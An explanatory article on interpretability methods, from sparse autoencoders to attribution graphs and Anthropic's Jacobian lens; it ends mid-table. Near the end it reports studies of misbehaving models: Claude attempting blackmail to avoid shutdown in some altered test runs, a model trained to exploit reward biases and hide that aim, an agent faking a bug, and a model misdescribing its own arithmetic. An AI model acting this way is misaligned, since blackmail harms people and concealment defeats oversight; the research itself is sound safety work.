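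f = ReLU(We·(x − bd) + be)

x̂ = Wd·f + bd

The constants in bd represent a typical pattern of activations. The autoencoder subtracts them at the start and adds them back at the end, so the features only describe how x differs from that pattern. Each row of We measures how strongly x points in one feature's direction. The constants in be can act as thresholds, like the 0.31 above, and ReLU sets every feature below its threshold to zero. Each column of Wd is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction.

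Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fm)

The first term is the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second term penalizes total feature activation, weighted by λ. Researchers usually fix the columns of Wd at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the numbers in f tiny and the columns long.

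The penalty makes the features worth reading, as the three arrows show. Suppose only feature 2 is present, so x is (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder could reconstruct x perfectly by using one feature to lower the first neuron by 0.5 and another to raise the second by 0.87, for a total activation of 1.37. It could do so equally accurately with the single direction d2 at strength 1, for a total activation of only 1. Over many recordings, the penalty therefore favours the three original directions, although the autoencoder is not given them in advance.

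The penalty also shrinks activations. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the best value for its activation f minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

A second side effect is that the autoencoder can merge features that occur together. If features 1 and 2 always do, a single feature can stand for their sum, (0.5, 0.87). This sum is also an arrow of length 1, so the single feature adds 1 to the penalty, while two separate features add 2. The autoencoder will therefore learn the pair as one feature. Its units depend partly on which things happen to occur together in the text, and it may merge things that the network being studied distinguishes.

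### Labels for millions of features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. They rated how well a person could interpret each unit, on a scale up to 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about the unit.

People cannot rate millions of features by hand, so researchers have other language models label them. Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI that did this for neurons, also in 2023. GPT-4 received pieces of text with a neuron's activation marked on each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. Then GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. The explanation's score measured how closely these predictions matched the real activations.

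The project covered the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. When an explanation captures half the variance, its predictions have half the squared error of always guessing the neuron's average activation. The low figure could mean that neurons have no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 wrote poor explanations. Many researchers took it as a reason to study features instead.

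The same procedure now labels autoencoder features in bulk, while *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) derives the label from the feature's internal representation instead. On Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features, a small Google model wrote the label "clamping" for one feature from layer 32 of Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B. The word could refer to a tool in a workshop, a surgical procedure or a limit on a number in a program. A reader would have to look at the texts that activate the feature to find out which, and can't tell from the label how reliably it predicts those texts.

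### The Golden Gate Bridge

In May 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that customers were using. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features. Some stood for cities, people, chemical elements or pieces of programming syntax, and others for deception or racism. Features with similar directions tended to concern related things. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was near features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco.

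The researchers then added the bridge feature to the model's internal representation of every word, and for 24 hours the public could talk to the result, Golden Gate Claude. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, reports that it worked the bridge into its response whatever the user asked. The experiment showed that the feature affected the output in the way its label predicted. It is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because in normal use the feature is never that strong on every word.

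The map was also incomplete. Anthropic's researchers had no estimate of how many features the model contained and did not know how they would tell when they had found them all. They thought finding them all might take more computing power than training the model had.

### What the autoencoders miss

Anthropic reported that the reconstructions for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained share, up to 35%, is a poor measure of how important the missing part is. A better test is to replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and measure how well it still predicts text.

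Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted at a single layer usually predicted the next token only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers would require inserting several autoencoders, which could make the predictions even worse.

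Bushnaq thought research papers tended to hide the problem because they reported the increase in prediction error on an ordinary scale. On that scale, an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0. But a model's error falls from 5.0 to 4.5 early in training, while reducing it from 2.0 to 1.5 takes enormous computing power. An autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the error by only a fraction of a point. Leo Gao basically agreed, and proposed also judging autoencoders by how fully people can explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda accepted the point too, but thought it was hard to convert the error accurately into computing power. He still expected the tool to be useful.

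Since then, researchers have trained autoencoders on many newer models. Neuronpedia hosts sets of them for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, along with Qwen Scope, which Alibaba made for its own models. The remaining error was one reason Google DeepMind's team changed its research direction in 2025.

Autoencoders trained on the same network can also find different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of a Llama model, changing only the random starting weights, and found that just 30% of the features matched. In the same year, Patrick Leask and colleagues split features further by training a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had found. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither the original feature nor its parts are obviously the right unit. *Rethinking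 SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports redundancy among the features, as well as hidden polysemanticity, the mixing of several meanings in one unit that autoencoders were meant to remove.

Some labels also proved more specific than the features they described. In the small 2023 model, one feature seemed to stand for God. Astral Codex Ten notes that such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and to some text with no apparent connection. Researchers even find readable-looking features when they train autoencoders on networks with random weights, so a feature's readability doesn't by itself show that the network learned it.

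A single direction may also be the wrong shape for some concepts. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects evidence that language models represent the days of the week and the months as loops, and the years of history as smooth curves. An autoencoder can cover the loop of days with a handful of features, each active on part of it, but a list of those features does not show that Monday follows Sunday. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* concludes that autoencoders can capture such curves, with complications, if people study groups of features together.

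Since nobody knows the true features of a large model, it is hard to tell which of the features an autoencoder finds are artifacts of the autoencoder itself. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a transformer trained on ordinary text and designed to have readable neurons, so researchers can check whether an autoencoder finds units they already know. In one example, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the behaviour under study. The check works for this transformer, but its results apply to other models only to the extent that their internals are similar.

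In 2022 Anthropic tried to make neurons more readable by replacing the simple function inside each one with a function called SoLU. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But the change may have made other features even harder to find.

### The case for neurons again

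Some evidence for readable neurons already existed. In 2023, Wes Gurnee, Max Tegmark and colleagues found that neurons in the early layers of language models mostly worked in combinations, for instance to recognise compound words, while the middle layers had specialised neurons, such as one for a particular programming language. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that representations become more specific, on average, as models grow. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits traced through the neurons in a transformer's ordinary layers can be described as compactly as those traced through autoencoder features.

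Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published on 15 October 2026. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that the early evidence for superposition was a mistake, including the evidence he had helped to find. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first untangling them with a second network.

He began with 4e:55. When he looked again at the pictures that activate it, he noticed almost at once that they share a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. It responds to the corners of pool tables too, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. These further cases are the best evidence for his reading, because no one would have predicted them from the old label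 "cats and cars". Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says that a revision of 30 October made the claim more careful. The neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata is more skeptical of the circuit in which dog neurons seemed to store a car feature. If they did store it, some later neuron should have weights that pick out that combination of dog neurons and recover the car. He found no such neuron, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

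He also trained new versions of InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since invented for other reasons. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He repeated this with networks that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small networks covered broad categories, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in the small networks should have combined unrelated things instead.

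Cammarata gives rough figures for language models. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In a sample of that size, chance alone could move the figure by about four percentage points either way.

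He attributes neurons that still look mixed to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect patterns related to those it already detects, then patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think them unrelated. Another neuron responded to "pr", to some strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

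### How far the claim reaches

The figures 1.7% and 90% cannot be compared, because they come from different models and the first is a share of neurons while the second is a share of poles. Even the results for GPT-2 XL, which was tested both times, rest on different standards. In 2023 a label had to predict more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations, whereas in 2026 the neuron had to have one main meaning. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the work is important, makes the same objection in *I Can See Everything*.

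Cammarata says the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97% in the small samples he studied closely. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and included one because early readers wanted a number.

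IBTimes UK reports that Nanda considers the definition of a single meaning too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The worry is reasonable, because people can find a theme in almost any collection if they try hard enough. A theme is credible when it predicts what the neuron will do on inputs that were not used to find it. The V shape and "pr" do well by that standard, but the essay does not show that the other neurons in the audit would.

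Readable neurons do not rule out superposition. When two neurons represent three features, the first can be positive only for feature 1 and negative for the other two, while the second is positive only for feature 2 and negative only for feature 3. In an audit, three of the four poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron), or 75%, would have exactly one meaning, even though the network is in superposition by construction. Combinations of neurons can therefore carry further information even when single neurons score highly. Cammarata's stronger argument against superposition is that he looked for later neurons that read such combinations and found none, but it concerns one circuit in an image network.

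He agrees that how much combinations matter is still an open question, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Nanda illustrates the danger with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Labeling each neuron correctly would not reveal the plan. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Potts called it little more than a hunch.

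Some people at OpenAI were far more enthusiastic, and one compared the publication to a major moment in the history of science. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* welcomes the essay more cautiously, allowing that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows. It also recalls Olah's remark that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

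Much of the excitement is about the final step of the argument, which Cammarata calls highly speculative. He compares a network to a crossword, where each solved word helps with the words that cross it. Understanding the whole network might then be easier than understanding only the part that matters most. A researcher who searches directly for "deception" has to guess which neurons are involved, but one who has already mapped the neighbouring neurons can see what they contribute. If the analogy is right, progress should speed up as researchers map more of a network, but nobody has mapped enough of a large model to know.

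### Small groups of neurons

In the essay, Cammarata promised a companion paper with technical results. In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, a test of the related idea that small groups of neurons work together as reusable units. They cite Cammarata's essay as a motivation, and their co-authors include Bushnaq, who had measured the damage from autoencoders.

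They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with public weights, on ten million pieces of text. For each text, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the predicted next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the token's log-probability changes with it. This approximates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. They kept the five most important neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups, without specifying in advance what the groups should do.

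Shilov and colleagues then tested the groups on new text by setting neurons to zero. A group counts as necessary if zeroing its neurons changes the model's prediction substantially. It counts as sufficient if the prediction changes little when the researchers keep the group and zero the other neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are important for almost everything. They measured the changes by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They required a divergence of at least 0.7 for necessity and at most 0.2 for sufficiency.

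One group consists of six neurons, in six different layers, that make the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing all six produced a median divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers (these six and four of the always-important neurons) produced a median divergence of 0.053. The neurons seem to combine their effects, so removing any one of them barely changes the output.

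Other groups of neurons complete brackets, choose between "is" and "are" after "there", or copy a file name from earlier in the text. A group of 42 supports multiplication. The model correctly completed "799 = 17 x" with 47, but wrote 43 without that group.

Groups like these may also change during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects and finds that fewer are needed as training goes on, even after the model has mastered the task. The number can also rise again. In one model, reaching a fixed level of control over agreement took 42 neurons at training step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, although most of the 21 stayed in use throughout.

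These results support the choice of neurons as units, but they cover only part of what a model does. Using groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers in 10.3% of new texts, at least four layers in 8.7%, and at least twelve in 3.3%. In the remaining texts, the method may have missed the relevant groups, or the computation may involve too many neurons for any small group to explain it.

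## Tracing a computation and putting it into words

Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that make a model follow "an" with a suitable word. To explain a single output, researchers must also show which parts contributed to it and how each affected the next, then describe this in words a person can follow. Some researchers trace the computation and write the description themselves, while others build tools that turn activations into words. Both approaches produce plain English, which can hide large differences in the evidence. A sentence about a network may describe a cause or a correlation, or repeat text that another model generated.

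### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching tests whether a particular internal state makes a difference to an output. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on one input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second input and note the output.
3. Run the second input again, but replace one activation with the value saved from the first run, and let the rest of the network carry on from there.
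4. Measure how far the output has moved.

The table shows what happens in network A when states from the run on (1, 0) replace those in the run on (1, 1).

| Copied from (1, 0) into (1, 1) | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| h1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Copying h2 alone changes the output from 0 to 2, as setting h2 to 0 did before. Nothing else differed between the two runs on (1, 1), so this is evidence for the causal claim that, when each input is 0 or 1, h2 carries the information that both are 1.

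One complication is that the patch in the third row puts network A into a state that no input produces, with h1 and h2 both equal to 1. The choice of runs also matters. Patching between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would change nothing, because h1 and h2 are the same for both inputs, and a careless observer might conclude that the hidden neurons don't affect the output.

Researchers run a language model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". If copying an internal state from the first run into the second makes "Paris" more likely, that state carries information about the landmark or its city. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is.

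In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used a refined version to find the circuit in GPT-2 that picks the right name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this on to a last group of heads, steering it away from "John", and that group copies the remaining name. The researchers found these connections by patching along single paths between heads, instead of changing a head's effect on everything.

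A large model has too many states to patch one at a time. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once, much as Shilov and colleagues estimated the contributions of neurons. It is fast but approximate, so researchers usually check the most important states with real patches.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers who use patching still have to guess which states are worth copying. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that maps the computation behind one output in what it called an attribution graph. Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

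The researchers first built a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for Haiku. Its features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they learn to predict the output of a layer of neurons instead of reconstructing existing activations. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. About 30 million features replaced Haiku's neurons.

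In Anthropic's tests on a smaller model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To correct such mistakes on the prompt they want to explain, researchers add the difference between the two models back as an error term at each point. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from earlier ones. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

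Fixing the attention patterns also makes the effects easy to calculate, since one feature's direct effect on another is then the first feature's activation times a weight. A graph for network A on (1, 1) would have an arrow of strength 2·1 = 2 from h1 to the output and one of strength 1·(−2) = −2 from h2. These add up to the output of 0.

The full graph of a language model has too many arrows to read. An algorithm prunes it by estimating how much each feature and arrow contributes to the output, directly or through others, and deleting those that contribute least. People then group features with related meanings and label the groups.

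In the best-known example, the model is given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas and outputs "Austin". The pruned graph has a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route accounts for only part of the answer.

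At this stage the graph is a causal hypothesis, because its arrows describe the replacement model. The researchers tested it on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and adding California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only part of the mechanism. Since the method takes attention patterns as given, it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The explanation also stops wherever a path leads back to an error term.

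The same work gives a reason not to rely on a model's account of its own computation. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones and carrying, the method taught in school. The description it generated did not match the traced computation.

### A model with few connections

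Tracing would be easier if each part of a network affected only a few others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with this property, which they described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* in November 2025. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

To find a circuit, researchers fixed as many parts of the model as possible at their average values while keeping it able to do a given task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit closes quoted text in a computer program. It detects the opening quotation mark, records whether it is single or double, uses attention to copy this information to the end of the text, and predicts the matching mark.

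Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. From this, the researchers correctly predicted, before trying such inputs, that a long list would dilute the signal and lead the model to make mistakes.

A sparse model is easier to read, but it needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the performance worse. Making the model larger improves both, but the team had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits give causal accounts only of these experimental models. The team tried training connections between a sparse model and an ordinary one, so that people could use the sparse model to study the ordinary one, but this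 work was at an early stage.

### Turning activations into words

A circuit needs a person to name its parts. Other methods start with an activation and produce a label or a text. The oldest of these is the probe, usually a linear formula that researchers train on labelled examples:

score = w·h + b

For example, h could be a model's activations on many sentences, and the probe could learn weights w and a constant b that give high scores to sentences in Spanish and low scores to the rest. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) note that each probe measures only the concept a researcher chose. They also note that a probe may pick up information the model does not use, since its result is a correlation. If network A had the extra neuron h3, a probe could read from it whether the first input is larger, although h3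 would have no effect on the output.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labelled examples. A transformer's last step turns its final activations into a probability for each token:

probabilities = softmax(W·norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activations, W turns them into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. This often works well in late layers but can produce gibberish in earlier ones, which may represent the same things differently.

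Methods at the other extreme write whole sentences. In May 2026 Anthropic presented natural language autoencoders, which pass activations through a text instead of the list of features used by a sparse autoencoder. One part writes a description of an activation, another reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and training rewards reconstructions closer to the original.

The text can express relations and ideas that take several words. But training only rewards text for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being true in every statement. A description might say that a nurse is asking about painkillers when the activation reflects only the painkillers. The mention of a nurse can remain as long as it does little harm to the reconstruction. Gurnee and colleagues warn of this risk of confabulation and note that the method takes more computation. Someone therefore has to check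 the description's claims by other means.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their own method in July 2026. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a ranked list of single tokens, as the logit lens does, but corrects for what the later layers usually do to an activation. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case it records how much a small change to each activation in one layer would change each activation in the final layer. The researchers calculated it for a thousand short texts and took the average:

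J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(J·h))

The average covers all texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t, so it includes effects on words the model might produce much later. If J left its input unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens. Averaging over many texts is meant to keep the model's general readiness to produce a word and remove effects specific to one context.

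Averaging can also remove too much. Suppose the inputs of network A are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When their sum is below 1, increasing x1 raises the output, and when it is above 1, increasing x1 lowers the output at the same rate. Each case occurs half the time, so the average effect of x1 is 0 and a lens at the input would show no effect. From the hidden layer onward, the rates are always 1 and −2, so averaging doesn't change them.

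In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens cannot read what is there.

The article *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

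Gurnee and colleagues tested their J-lens on six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate steps the model had to work out. The J-lens recovered these steps more reliably than the logit lens on every set, though on some the margin was small. They also tried the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer to match the model's final prediction. It was the best at predicting the output, but this made it worse at showing the intermediate steps, which it tended to skip. On one question, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from the start of the middle layers.

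### Exchanging one silent word for another

Each token has its own direction in the J-lens. The J-space consists of the activations that a few of these directions can build, usually no more than 25 at a time. The same neurons also carry everything else, so the J-space is not a separate place in the network. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations.

Reading "soccer" in Claude's activations just before it names the sport it was thinking of shows only a correlation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that the activations might reflect the answer without affecting it, as a scoreboard tracks a game. To test whether they affect the answer, the researchers swapped the strengths of two directions. For example, strengths of 5 for "soccer" and 1 for "rugby" would become 1 and 5, with the rest of the activation unchanged. After such a swap,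 Claude said it had thought of rugby.

The same procedure works on steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. After the researchers replaced the intermediate step "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps changed the model's top answer as intended in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

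The model seems to use the animal before it has the number. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction had worked because it already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other representations of the same concept would work as well in the swaps. They recorded a concept's average activations without using the J-lens, split this average into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part. For reports, such as naming the sport, they counted a swap as successful if the new word was among the model's five most likely outputs. For two-step questions, the new answer had to be the most likely output.

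| What the researchers swapped | Reports | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder contained most of the variance, about 93% for reports, but had much less effect. Based on the last row, most of that effect seems to have come from later layers using the remainder to put the concept back into the J-space.

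A model can also carry information outside the J-space. Viswanath, a forum user, injected only the part of a concept that lies outside the J-space into a model and reported that the model never named the concept, while a natural language autoencoder named it nearly every time. Nobody has reviewed this informal test. If the result holds up, a list of the words a model is ready to say omits information that other methods can read.

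One direction can also serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In its summary, Anthropic takes this as evidence that Claude uses one shared representation for all of these questions. Results were more mixed in a larger test of 192 trials, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Swaps gave the right new answer in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, possibly because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the directions for number words don't match how it represents them.

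Some tasks do not depend on the J-space even when it contains the relevant word. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, though the word had a causal role only in the first.

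In a related experiment, Claude had to continue a text while keeping its lines to the usual length. No numbers appeared in the J-lens, although Claude must have used the length to break the lines in the right places. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and Claude answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where Claude broke the lines.

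In the paper, the researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. This procedure is more limited than the one described in Anthropic's summary, which has them deleting the J-space entirely. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. Performance on school-level maths fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own output.

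### Reading what a model does not write

Developers could use such readings to look for thoughts that a model leaves out of its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tried this in a staged scenario in which Claude, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Claude had written anything, the J-lens showed the words "leverage" and "blackmail" as Claude read about the affair, but also "fake" and "fictional".

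To find out whether Claude's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour, researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". Claude then wrote in 3% of runs that the situation was a test, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. So the suspicion was one cause of its good behaviour, but Claude still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs.

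Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its training rewards and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readings at the start of its answers, even when the question was something like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in the readings of a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word in the model with the hidden aim. However, the researchers running the test knew what to look for. An auditor who did not would have had to notice these two words among others such as "chat" and "assistant".

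Gurnee and colleagues point out that even a correct list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", does not show how the words are related. If a language model had rejected Lucie's loan application, she could not tell from a list with "income", "late" and "French" which of these had counted against her. The lens also splits "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, into two separate words, and some readings make no sense. The researchers do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough for safety, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

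The researchers also used the J-space to change behaviour. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty when someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Training lowered the model's dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared in the J-lens before the model answered. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. In a second test, in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive, the same removal undid only part of the improvement.

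### A workspace like the brain's?

The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read from. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a version of the theory, commented on the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* at Anthropic's invitation. They call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They see good evidence that Claude makes selected information available for flexible use, and early signs that it monitors itself.

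In their first draft, they said that an important feature of the theory was missing, the sudden jump in the brain between a stimulus staying out of the workspace and entering it. Anthropic's researchers then added an experiment in which they blended the input for two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions. From about the layer where the J-lens starts to give readable words, the activations settled on one country or the other.

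The draft also describes 25 active concepts as suspiciously many, since people can hold only about three or four things in mind. In further tests, Claude read lists of unrelated words, and only about six of the words were in the J-space at once, with one or two in any single layer. Many of the 25 directions seem to be aspects of the same idea.

Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between the brain and Claude. The brain keeps its workspace active through loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction and can return to an idea only through later tokens. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. As evidence of self-monitoring, they cite the word "damn", which appeared in the J-lens when Claude was told not to think of something and thought of it anyway. The word appeared in 82% of such trials, but Gurnee and colleagues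 are more cautious because they have not shown that the failure caused it, and the instruction alone might have.

None of this settles whether Claude feels anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. For explainability, the useful part of the theory is its prediction about which information a model can report. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic also requested, found that the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions about the lens, but warned that it is easy to read too much into results that people interpret afterwards.

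Outsiders can check some of the findings, because Anthropic released its code and Neuronpedia calculated lenses for dozens of open models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* puts the spider question to Qwen, which answers it correctly without writing out any reasoning. The test on Gemma repeated the reading but not the swap, so it reproduced only a correlation. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) includes a contribution from Neel Nanda, who independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. The forum post *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much smaller and older model. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large commercial models and left open whether small ones have a comparable workspace.

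## Testing whether an internal explanation is true

An explanation of a network can name real neurons, give each a sensible label, and still be false. Suppose Lucie's bank says that twelve neurons in SmartCredit detect late card payments and that these neurons lowered her score. The neurons might respond to late payments but have no effect on the score, like the idle neuron h3. They might lower the score but respond to youth, which often goes with late payments. The explanation might hold for Lucie but not for most other applicants. Or the bank's method might find twelve "late payment" neurons in any network, even an untrained one.

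A false explanation can sound as plausible as a true one. They differ in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the system actually does. Researchers have no known correct explanation of a network like SmartCredit to compare against, so they rely on indirect tests.

### Four tests

| Test | An account passes if |
|---|---|
| Necessity | changing the parts it names changes the output |
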